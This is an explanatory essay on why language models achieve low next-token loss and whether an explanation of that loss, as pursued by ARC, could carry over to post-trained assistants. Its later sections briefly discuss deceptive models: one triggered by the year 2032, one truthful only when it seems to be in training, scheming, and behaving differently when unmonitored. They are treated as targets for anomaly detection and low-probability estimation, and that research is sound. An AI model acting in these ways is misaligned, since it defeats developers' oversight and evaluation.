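# Explaining why language models predict text well, and whether that explains their behaviour after post-training

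## What is next-token loss, and what happens after pre-training?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Developers first train the network to predict each next piece of text in an enormous quantity of existing writing, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions or carry out tasks on a computer. The goal of the first stage can be written in one line of algebra, but it is far less clear how a particular trained network meets that goal, or how doing so leads to the behaviour of the finished assistant.

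### Tokens, weights and pre-training

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) report an average of four to five characters per token for the models they examined. One of these, OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI, has a list of 100,278 tokens, so at every position in a text it returns 100,278 probabilities that add up to one. To generate text, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

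The model computes these probabilities using layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes a weight as the strength of one connection between units. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever the input. Activations are the values the units take while processing a particular text, so they vary with the input. Most current models use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention lets the computation at one position in the text use information from earlier positions.

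Pre-training starts from random weights. The training program takes a batch of text, compares the network's probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. It then repeats this with another batch. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process more fully than most developers' reports do. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. Each batch held 8 million tokens, so the weights were adjusted well over half a million times. The resulting network, before any later training, is called the base model.

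A base model continues documents. If the text so far is a customer's question, a second customer's question may be a good continuation. But continuing a document well can require inferring a rule from the text. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which a model trained only on next-token prediction will complete with 12. The two finished sums show that the rule is to add the numbers and then add one.

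The line between a base model and an assistant is less clear than the definition suggests, because a base model may already have been trained on a good deal of text written in the style of an assistant. After the main run, Ettinger and colleagues trained their model on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, a step that developers call midtraining. The objective was still next-token prediction, but they deliberately included instructions with answers and written-out chains of reasoning to prepare the model for later training. This matters when comparing a base model with the assistant made from it.

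### The loss and its two parts

Next-token loss is the average, over all positions in a body of text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a model $q$,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

If the loss is computed with natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 100,278 tokens in OLMo 2's vocabulary would have a loss of 11.5 nats. A model that always spread it evenly over about seven tokens, one of them correct, would have a loss of 2 nats. The loss is an average per token, so it also depends on how long the tokens are. Scheibner and colleagues therefore convert it to a loss per character before comparing models with different tokenizers.

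No model can bring this number down to zero on ordinary text, because writers have choices. Suppose that $p$ is the true distribution of the next token after a given context, meaning the frequencies that one would find in an unlimited supply of text of the same kind. Since $-\log q$ equals $-\log p + \log (p/q)$, averaging both sides over the text gives an exact split, which Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, work out for every context length:

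$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log p]}_{\text{entropy of the text}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log \frac{p}{q}\right]}_{\text{divergence of the model from the text}}$$

The entropy depends only on the text. The divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. The entropy is therefore the lowest possible loss, and any loss above it is the model's error.

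Suppose only two tokens ever follow a certain phrase, "now" with true probability 0.9 and "soon" with true probability 0.1, and the model assigns them 0.8 and 0.2.

- The loss is $-(0.9 \ln 0.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.362$ nats.
- The entropy is $-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.325$ nats.
- The divergence is the difference, about 0.037 nats.

Even a perfect model would still have nine tenths of this loss. Low loss requires the right degree of confidence as well as the right guess. Suppose a second model gives 0.99 to "now" and 0.01 to "soon". Its favourite token is the same, but its loss is about 0.470 nats and its error is nearly four times as large, because it gives too little probability to "soon", which comes next one time in ten.

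Nobody knows $p$ for real text, which makes a model's loss hard to explain. We can measure the total loss precisely but, as *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out, we cannot tell from the total alone how much of it is entropy and how much is error. A good model's loss gives an upper bound on the entropy, and a better model's loss would give a tighter one.

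Scheibner and colleagues compared four models' average uncertainty about the next token with their actual loss. In three of the models, the two agreed closely when the context was long; the fourth, Qwen3 8B, was more confident than its loss warranted. The researchers caution that such agreement does not necessarily mean a model is close to the truth. For example, a predictor that ignores the context and always assigns each token its overall frequency in the language has an average uncertainty exactly equal to its loss, but it is a poor model of text.

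For these reasons, a model's loss is low only by comparison. Explaining why it is low means explaining why it is so far below the loss of a crude predictor such as this one.

### What developers do after pre-training

Post-training covers everything done to a base model afterwards. The methods fall into a few families, and developers usually apply several in turn.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training with the same loss formula on chosen examples, typically a user's request followed by a good response. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that retrained OLMo 2 under controlled conditions, shows the one common modification, which is to compute the loss only on the assistant's tokens. The model still uses the user's words as context, but it isn't trained to predict them.

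In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of learning to predict a reference text. Each response receives a score, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores derive from people's preferences. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, developers commonly fit a second network (a reward model) to the raters' choices, and the language model then trains against the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on stored pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model or fresh responses. It makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

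*The Path Not Taken* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as replacing subjective human judgement with signals that a program can verify. Developers usually use it for mathematics and code, where the program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. In the OLMo 2 study, the model produced a group of answers to each problem, and the training program scored each answer relative to the others in its group. A small penalty also discouraged the model from drifting far from its starting point. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes an intermediate method for work with no single correct answer. Another language model grades each response against a written list of criteria and combines the grades into one number, so the grader's reliability limits how far the training can be trusted.

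The order of these steps varies. Ettinger and colleagues trained their reasoning model with fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on mostly checkable tasks. They also trained separate models with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so that researchers could see what the base model's data contributes.

Post-training took much less computation than pre-training for Olmo 3, an openly documented model with 32 billion weights. On a cluster of 1,024 processors, producing the base model took about 47 days, and post-training the first release took about 9. The team later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, using roughly 12% as much processor time as the main pre-training run. Commercial developers publish much less, and their proportions may well differ. Post-training can have a large effect even when it uses a small share of the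 computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of recent gains in capability to post-training and to extra computation when models are used.

The most important difference between these stages is how the model is scored. In pre-training, and more narrowly in supervised fine-tuning, the model is scored on how well it predicts a given text, and that text sets a lower limit on the loss. Reinforcement learning has no text to match, so a response can receive the highest reward even if hardly anyone on the web would have written it.

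### What "why is the loss low?" can mean

People who ask why a language model predicts text well may be asking different questions. One is why text is predictable. English is predictable because it has spelling, grammar, stock phrases, topics that persist for pages, and facts that many writers repeat. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured this predictability before language models existed by having people guess the next character of a passage. Scheibner and colleagues remark that the training objective of today's models is essentially the same guessing game. An answer to this question describes the lowest average loss any predictor could achieve and how it falls with more context, neither of which depends on neural networks.

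Other researchers, working in learning theory, ask why repeatedly adjusting billions of weights produces a good predictor when so many settings of those weights would predict badly. Cagnetta and colleagues offer a recent partial answer. They use two measurable statistics of a body of text to predict how fast the loss falls as the amount of training data grows, and the prediction fits small transformers of two different designs. They assume that the network quickly learns any structure within the stretch of context it can already use, and they expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. Because a theory of this sort covers a whole class of networks, it does not describe what any particular network computes.

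The central question is which computation a given network, with its weights as they are, uses to turn the text so far into good probabilities for the next token, and why that computation works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the insides of networks to answer such questions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines its goal as explanations that are causal, mechanistic and open to refutation. Paul Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks, and his 2026 essay *Returning to ARC* describes how far off such explanations are. He can measure how many randomly generated mathematics problems GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, solves, but he cannot predict that rate from an analysis of how the network works.

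A good theory of text or of training would not be enough to predict how a given network responds to an unusual request, because loss is an average and rare cases barely affect it. If some kind of context accounts for one token in a million, an error of 5 nats on every such token adds only 0.000005 nats to the loss. Two networks can therefore have practically the same loss and still respond very differently to such a request, so we have to examine the particular network to know what it will do.

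Even a complete explanation of the network's computation still needs facts about the text to account for the loss. In the toy case above, a complete analysis of the weights could explain why the model gives "now" a probability of 0.8, but it could not establish that "now" follows nine times in ten. That frequency is a fact about writers, and we need it to calculate the loss. There is also nothing about the network to explain below the entropy floor.

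The public mostly uses models that have been through post-training, so an explanation of low loss that covered only the base model would have limited practical use. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025), former ARC researcher David Matolcsi reports that ARC hopes developers can build up an explanation during pre-training and then adapt it to whatever the later model does.

Suppose a chat model refuses to help someone break into a neighbour's email account, however the user words the request. Can we explain why its base model predicts text so well in a way that needs little further information or search to explain the refusal too?

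## Which regularities of text make the loss low?

Many explanations of low loss start from a regularity in human writing instead of from the network. According to these explanations, a predictor that learned the regularity would have about the loss we observe. Several of them explain the average loss well. A harder test is whether they also help explain a particular behaviour, such as the chat model's refusal to help break into an email account.

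### Scaling laws

A language model's loss falls smoothly as developers make the model larger or train it on more text. A scaling law is a formula for this decline, which researchers obtain by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to their final losses. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the best-known formula:

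$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. Each term represents a different reason the loss is above zero.

- $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, so it is an estimate of the entropy of the text.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the error that would remain even after perfect training, because a transformer with $N$ weights cannot match the ideal predictor.
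- $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra error that comes from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

The published constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The team used its results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For this model the formula gives

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94 \text{ nats per token (rounded at the end).}$$

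These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours and positions of points in a published chart, then refitted the formula and obtained $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.35$ and $\beta = 0.37$. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding $\beta$ to two decimal places had added further error to the published formula.

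With the corrected, unrounded constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97 nats, close to the earlier figure. But the estimated entropy is higher, so the part of the loss due to the model's error drops from about 0.25 to 0.16 nats.

The practical advice has held up better than the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended doubling the training text whenever the model doubles in size, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this advice holds under various changes to the analysis. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) argue that the formula itself has no strong theoretical basis. They fitted a separate curve for each model size, which matched the Chinchilla data much better, partly because it uses many more adjustable constants. In these fits, the data exponent varied from about 0.3 to 0.6. *Ambiguous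 Fits* (2026) adds that the starting values in the standard fitting procedure are entirely heuristic.

Even a perfect scaling law would explain little about particular behaviours, because it has no term for the text's content. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Jurassic-1, an older and larger model, on 16 kinds of text. Chinchilla predicted 14 of them better, but not mathematics problems or the logs of a technical chat channel. Very limited networks can also follow similar scaling curves. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced several well-known scaling results using transformers with only two layers and 100 tokens of context. Their average exponent for model size was 0.35, almost the same as in the corrected Chinchilla fit.

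### Short patterns of tokens

To explain individual predictions, we need to know which patterns in the text matter for them. The simplest candidates are n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. An n-gram model predicts what follows "loved to" by counting the tokens that came after it in the training text.

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured how often counts like these reproduce a transformer's predictions. He trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories generated by a larger language model. He defined 378 counting rules. Each rule takes up to seven of the most recent tokens, keeps some, ignores others and treats the rest as wildcards. It then finds every matching stretch of the training text and converts the counts of the next token into probabilities.

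At every position in 100 unseen stories, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. That rule had the same most probable token as the transformer 78% of the time, or 79% under another measure of closeness. For a larger transformer trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. On the stories, agreement rose from 30% for rules that could use only one token of context to 54% for rules that could use three.

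Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction, so these results do not show that counting explains most of what the transformer does. When he instead always used the longest run of recent tokens (up to seven) that occurs in the training text, the predictions agreed with the transformer's only 57% of the time on the stories and 44% on Wikipedia. Most of the difficulty lies in working out which parts of the context matter. The rules, which Nguyen calls "descriptions, not explanations", do not explain how the transformer does this.

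The loss also depends on more than which token is most likely. On Wikipedia, even the best rule would have to move 39% of its probability to different tokens, on average, to match the transformer.

*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that transformers did worse than simple counting methods on artificial languages with arbitrary n-gram probabilities. This is some evidence that transformers are not particularly good at storing counts, which makes it less likely that they predict real text well mainly by storing a large table of n-grams.

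We can learn more about a single prediction from n-gram rules than from scaling laws, because we can use the rules to find training text that supports that prediction. But n-gram rules cannot account for the refusal, because a window of seven tokens no longer contains the request once the model is a few tokens into its reply.

### Many skills, learned in order of frequency

Nguyen also found that the transformer's predictions first moved towards those of the short rules, then away from them and towards those of the longer rules. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), uses a similar idea about the order of learning to explain the shape of the loss curve. They suppose that a language model learns many separate skills and facts, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most frequently useful quanta first. These frequencies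 follow a power law, meaning that a quantum's frequency falls in proportion to a fixed power of its rank.

The derivation is short. Number the skills from the most to the least frequently useful, and suppose that each prediction depends on exactly one of them. The share of predictions that depend on skill $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the number that makes the shares add up to one. Suppose also that a prediction has an average loss of $b$ before the model learns the relevant skill and a lower average loss of $a$ afterwards. A model with the first $n$ skills then has the loss

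$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}.$$

The sum is the share of predictions that depend on a skill the model lacks, and replacing it with an integral gives the power law. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, $n$ is proportional to $N$, so the loss above the floor shrinks as $N^{-\alpha}$.

The argument for data is similar. Suppose a network needs $\tau$ relevant examples to learn a skill. A training set of $D$ examples contains about $D p_k$ that involve skill $k$, so the rarest skill the network learns is skill $n$, where $D p_n = \tau$. Therefore $n$ grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, so the loss above the floor shrinks as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

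A smooth loss curve could thus be the sum of many sudden improvements. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, but their average loss declined smoothly.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. In Pythia, a family of openly available models, the loss on some tokens drops suddenly at a certain model size, but on most tokens it improves at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions depend on several skills. They acknowledge that it may be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process with no separate skills.

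They also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would push the model's weights in similar directions during training. One group contained tokens that continue a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell with rank roughly as a power law with exponent −1.24, whereas the theory, given the measured loss curve, implied −1.08. They put the uncertainty in their method at 0.2 or more, so they regarded the two exponents as compatible.

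However, Barkeshli and colleagues found that the measurement of the loss curve had omitted the floor $E$, and that including it nearly doubles the exponent for model size. That would change the expected value to roughly −1.16, which is closer to the observed value. But both predictions pass the test, so it provides little support for either.

The relationship between the two exponents is a better test. If the exponent for model size is 0.34, as in the original Chinchilla fit, the theory implies a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. With the corrected fit, the theory implies 0.26, well below the corrected data exponent of 0.37 (standard error 0.02). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with the number of training steps.

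Michaud and colleagues suggest that, if the theory is right, we could forecast when a model will acquire a skill by estimating how often that skill helps to predict the training text. But their groups of tokens are only examples of what a model can do, and finding the mechanism behind each one would take further work inside the network. We might use the frequency of text like the refusal to judge whether the base model can write one, but not to judge which requests the model refuses after post-training.

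### How much context a model can use

Cagnetta and colleagues explain the data exponent without assuming separate skills. Their theory uses two statistics of text. The first is the entropy of the next token given the previous $n$ tokens, which falls towards a limit as $n$ grows, with the remaining gap shrinking as $n^{-\gamma}$. The second is the strength of the correlation between tokens $n$ places apart, which decays as $n^{-\kappa}$.

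1. Estimating a correlation from $D$ tokens of text involves random error of about $D^{-1/2}$.
2. A correlation is detectable only if it is larger than this error. Setting $n^{-\kappa}$ equal to $D^{-1/2}$ shows that the longest usable context grows as $D^{1/(2\kappa)}$.
3. If the network quickly learns to make good use of that context, the main remaining error comes from the tokens further back. The loss above its limit therefore shrinks as $D^{-\gamma/(2\kappa)}$.

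In TinyStories, the measured values were $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\kappa = 0.88$, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185 and imply that doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much text. In WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the values were 0.265 and 0.94, which give a predicted exponent of 0.141. The exponents of real training runs agreed with both predictions, within the margin of error, over most of the range tested.

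The result is impressive because the researchers did not adjust any constants to fit the loss curves. But the usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and nobody has yet shown that the theory works for the far longer contexts of commercial models. The prediction also depends partly on neural networks. Long contexts are too varied to measure $\gamma$ by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models. Several different designs, including one based on n-gram counts, gave consistent results, which makes the estimate more credible.

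Barkeshli and colleagues showed that a loss curve can follow a power law even when the data contain no power laws. They generated sequences by moving at random between about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links, then trained small transformers to predict the next point. The correlations in these sequences decay exponentially, which is faster than any power law. The loss still followed a power law in both model size and amount of data.

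We should expect something like this because anyone who estimates a fixed table of probabilities by counting will make sampling errors, and these alone cause the excess loss to shrink as $1/D$. The shape of the curve is therefore poor evidence for separate skills or for power laws in text. This weakness is less of a problem for Cagnetta and colleagues, who predicted the value of the exponent as well as the shape.

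The same experiments suggest that the exponent does depend on the data. The exponent for model size was 0.98 on text generated from a table of token pairs, 0.55 on text from a one-layer transformer, and 0.50 on text from a two-layer one. All these findings concern how fast the average loss falls, so they don't help explain the refusal.

### Working out what produced the text

Another account begins with the process that generates the text. Suppose a program writes each document in one of two modes. In the first mode it prints "yes" 90% of the time, and in the second only 20% of the time. A reader who first thinks both modes are equally likely, and then sees one "yes", should raise the probability of the first mode to 82%. The probability that the next word is also "yes" is then 77%. The mode is the hidden state of the process, and the reader's probabilities for the possible hidden states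 are called a belief state. The belief state contains everything from the earlier text that helps predict what comes next.

A network trained only to predict tokens is never given the hidden state, but it could reduce its loss by computing the belief state. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested whether transformers do this, using artificial data from processes whose hidden states the researchers knew. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, and we can draw it as a point in a triangle. The possible points form a fractal, which the researchers calculated in advance.

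They then recorded the transformer's activations at every input position from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. A linear projection of these activations onto two dimensions closely reproduced the predicted fractal.

This result is more relevant to particular behaviours than a loss curve is, because the theory predicts what the activations should contain for each input. However, a successful projection shows only that the information is present, not how the network computes the belief state or what the later layers do with it.

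The larger difficulty is that the researchers knew the process that generated their data, but nobody knows the equivalent process for human writing. For the refusal, the hidden states might include what kind of speaker is replying and what the user intends to do. We would have to identify these states in a real network, then find out how post-training changes their effect on its replies.

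## Why ask for one explanation that covers later behaviours?

ARC wants to explain what finished models do. It is interested in next-token loss because developers train models to predict text before they train them to be assistants. Its researchers hope to build an explanation while a network trains, by recording each piece of structure as training adds it to the weights. For most of that time there is no assistant yet, so there are no refusals to explain, but researchers can explain why the network has become better at predicting text.

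A person would not be able to read the explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes one that is written in a formal language and may be as large and incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm would take the explanation and the network's weights as input and estimate, for example, how often the chat model helps someone break into an email account.

One explanation that covers many later behaviours would also save a lot of work, because developers often make several models from the same base model. Suppose that explaining a stage of training takes as long as the stage itself, an amount of work that ARC would consider small if it avoided a catastrophe. Olmo 3 took 47 days to pre-train and 9 to post-train. At that pace, researchers who could reuse their explanation of the base model would explain five assistants built from it in 47 + 5 × 9 = 92 days. Starting again for each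 assistant would take 5 × 56 = 280 days.

### The argument and where it could fail

Matolcsi, who reported ARC's hope of adapting one explanation to whatever the later model does, accepts that this is possible in theory. Next-token prediction is so general that a little post-training can direct the resulting capabilities at almost any task, so an explanation of it could perhaps be equally general. But he finds the prospect "very daunting". ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand objections to its plans.

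The argument depends on three premises:

1. Pre-training builds the capabilities, and limited post-training redirects them.
2. An adequate explanation of the low loss covers the machinery behind those capabilities.
3. Researchers can update the explanation about as cheaply as developers update the model.

Even if pre-training builds the capabilities, an explanation of the loss may not cover them. The assistant keeps a capability because the mechanisms behind it are already in the weights, and a developer can redirect them without knowing where they are or how they work. But an explanation of the loss also explains the assistant's capabilities only if it describes those mechanisms.

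Suppose a base model has a mechanism for imitating a cautious professional who turns down improper requests, but rarely uses it. Because rare cases barely affect the average loss, an explanation could omit this mechanism and still account for the loss almost perfectly. A short round of fine-tuning could make the mechanism control every reply while changing the model only slightly. The explanation would then be missing the part of the model that matters most to its behaviour.

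A defender of ARC's plan could reply that training built the mechanism because it reduced the loss, if only slightly, so an explanation that develops alongside the weights should capture it too. Matolcsi was not persuaded by an argument of this kind. He points out that the search for explanations has limited resources, and that it would have to explain scheming reliably even when scheming does nothing for the model's performance, without using those resources on countless other details that matter just as little. He does not see what would make the search choose scheming over those details.

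An explanation can also cover the right part of the network in too little detail. ARC's 2022 essay *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of a model that often predicts a human face will appear on camera. The model might do this because it represents a person standing in front of the camera, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. A useful explanation has to distinguish between these two reasons.

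A base model might predict a refusal after a request for help breaking into a computer because it infers that the request would harm someone, or because it detects the word "hack". If nearly all such requests in the training text contain that word, the two mechanisms produce almost the same loss, but they would respond very differently to a request without the word. An explanation that covers only how well the model predicts refusals would therefore be of little use for the chat model, even if it accounted for the loss perfectly.

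The premise that post-training only redirects existing capabilities is also open to objection, since it is less plausible after long reinforcement learning than after training on a few thousand example conversations. Matolcsi also points out that an agent's success may depend on a Python interpreter, the web or the people it talks to. Analysing the base model's weights can't fully explain why those work, so explaining the agent's success requires some facts about the outside world.

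ARC's 2022 essay argues that searching for an explanation of an updated model should take no longer than searching for the updated model itself. The argument applies when developers improve a model by trying small random changes to its weights and keeping those that help. It also requires that researchers have a good explanation of the current model, and that each change to the model requires an equal or smaller change to the explanation. ARC thought it very plausible that the argument would extend to gradient descent, the method developers actually use, but did not prove it.

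The essay also describes a difficulty with this argument. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in the grid may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells, so an explanation can be larger than the system it explains. ARC's answer was that such a pattern matters only if it often appears by chance when the game runs, so a search that uses no more compute than running the game should find it. This changes the premise, because the compute needed to find an explanation now depends on the compute used to run the model as well as to train it.

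These premises remain conjectures. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Matolcsi gives the ambitious plan a roughly zero chance of working. Mike Winer of ARC, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. He says continued failure to find good toy examples would be a "huge red flag".

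### What it means to specialise an explanation

Before ARC aimed to explain everything a network has learned, it wrote in an overview that high-quality explanations for every aspect of a model's behaviour would probably be too hard to find. It proposed concentrating on behaviour that could be catastrophic, using a scoring rule that rewarded quality only where it mattered. This is hard to do during pre-training, because nobody yet knows exactly which behaviours the later model will have.

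In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, Christiano described a different plan. Researchers would build up the advice, written π, during training to make sense of the model itself, rather than choose it to explain particular questions. For a network with a trillion weights, he hopes for a single π of roughly a trillion numbers that helps answer typical questions about it.

The advice can leave out some details of the network's behaviour, because the estimator can work them out. ARC illustrates this with a circuit that takes 100 input bits and returns 0 or 1. Suppose that only the first 10 bits affect the output and that, by chance, the circuit returns 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice should include the fact that the other 90 bits do not matter. It should omit the 49%, because that figure has no deeper explanation and the estimator can find it by checking the 1,024 cases.

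Another reason to require one explanation for many questions is that if researchers needed to estimate only one number, the advice could simply contain the answer. To rule this out, ARC gives the network a second input, called the context, which can stand for a question about the network. The advice must be fixed before anyone draws the context at random, and the estimates must be accurate on average over those draws, so including the answer to one question is of little use.

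This standard still allows poor estimates for some unusual questions. For example, a context could be a complicated computer program that the network has to run, and advice written before anyone chose the program cannot explain how it behaves. Christiano's plan therefore allows more advice for questions that take longer to state. A very specific question that takes $n$ bits to state may require about $n$ more bits of advice.

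This gives a precise meaning to specialising an explanation. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, $q$ a question about one behaviour, and $\sigma$ the additional advice for that question. An estimator $G$ with a computing budget $m$ then returns

$$\hat a = G_m(q \mid \theta, \pi, \sigma), \qquad |\pi| \lesssim |\theta|, \qquad |\sigma| \lesssim n,$$

where the vertical bars around a symbol mean its length and $\lesssim$ means "at most about". A general explanation specialises to the behaviour if some $\sigma$ of this length makes $\hat a$ at least as accurate as an estimate from random samples that uses the same amount of computation. Finding $\sigma$ must also be cheap compared with finding π. Christiano's figure limits only the length of the additional advice, so the cost of finding it needs a separate argument.

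For the email example, $q$ might be "How often does the model help when a user asks to break into a neighbour's account?" With a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, even a 50-token question takes at most about 830 bits, which adds very little to an explanation with billions or trillions of numbers.

However, Christiano's figure applies to questions about one fixed network, and post-training changes the weights. A natural extension is to count the change in the weights as part of the question. If fine-tuning shifts every weight slightly, writing down all the shifts could take about as many bits as the network itself. But the shifts come from applying a known procedure to a limited set of examples, and describing the procedure and the examples may take far fewer bits.

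Writing down 10,000 example conversations of 500 tokens each takes at most about 83 million bits. A network with 32 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes 512 billion bits, or about 6,000 times as many. If the original weights, the fine-tuning program and its random choices are known, the examples determine the new weights. A short additional explanation is therefore conceivable, although the effects of a change may take a long time to work out even when its description is short.

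If the additional advice were nearly as long as π, or took as much work to find, the general explanation would save researchers very little, because they would in effect be explaining the assistant from scratch.

### What the explanations are for

Matolcsi writes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) that the standard for explaining a model's behaviour well enough is always a little fuzzy. ARC makes the goal more concrete by asking what developers could do with its explanations.

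One use is estimating rare failures. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines this task using a model $M$, a distribution $D$ of inputs and a test $C$ that returns 1 if an output has some property of interest. The task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[C(M(x)) = 1\right]$$

even when the probability is too small for ordinary sampling to detect. In the email example, $D$ would contain many wordings of the request, and $C$ would return 1 whenever the reply helped the user. If the model fails once in a billion requests, a developer who examines a million replies will most likely see no failures.

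ARC gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$, so direct sampling would need about $10^{18}$ samples. Someone who understood this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

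This calculation depends heavily on whether the three conditions share a cause. If a single mechanism in the network caused all three, the probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. An explanation of the assistant would have to include any such mechanism, even one that dates from pre-training.

*Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes the first experiments on language models, which used transformers with one to four layers. A method that used the network's internals did better than ordinary sampling but worse than sophisticated versions of importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects the estimate for that bias. Nobody had anything close to a full explanation of these transformers, so the result is stronger evidence against this method than against using explanations. ARC has since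 turned to simpler networks.

A second use is predicting what a model will do when its inputs change. Hilton's example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Christiano describes a model that gives true answers only when its input appears to come from training. He argues in *Returning to ARC* that if developers understood why a model's predictions were good on the training data, they could forecast when those predictions would become less accurate. A base model may well have the mechanisms needed for this kind of deception, because inferring when and why someone wrote a document helps predict its next words.

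In a discussion below the essay, Christiano illustrated such a forecast with a chess program. If asked how likely the program was to win a particular game, the estimator would give a lower probability when the program was not trying to win, because the explanation would include the mechanisms by which trying improves its chances. The estimator would never report that the program had stopped trying, however. A developer could similarly ask how likely the chat model is to help with a break-in if the conversation suggests that nobody is monitoring it.

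The third use is noticing when a model produces an acceptable-looking output by an unusual mechanism. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with a system that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The cameras may show the diamond because it is still there or because someone has tampered with the cameras. If researchers could explain why the cameras normally show the diamond, they might be able to flag cases where that explanation does not apply. ARC hopes developers could then train a model to avoid both these flags and visibly bad outputs.

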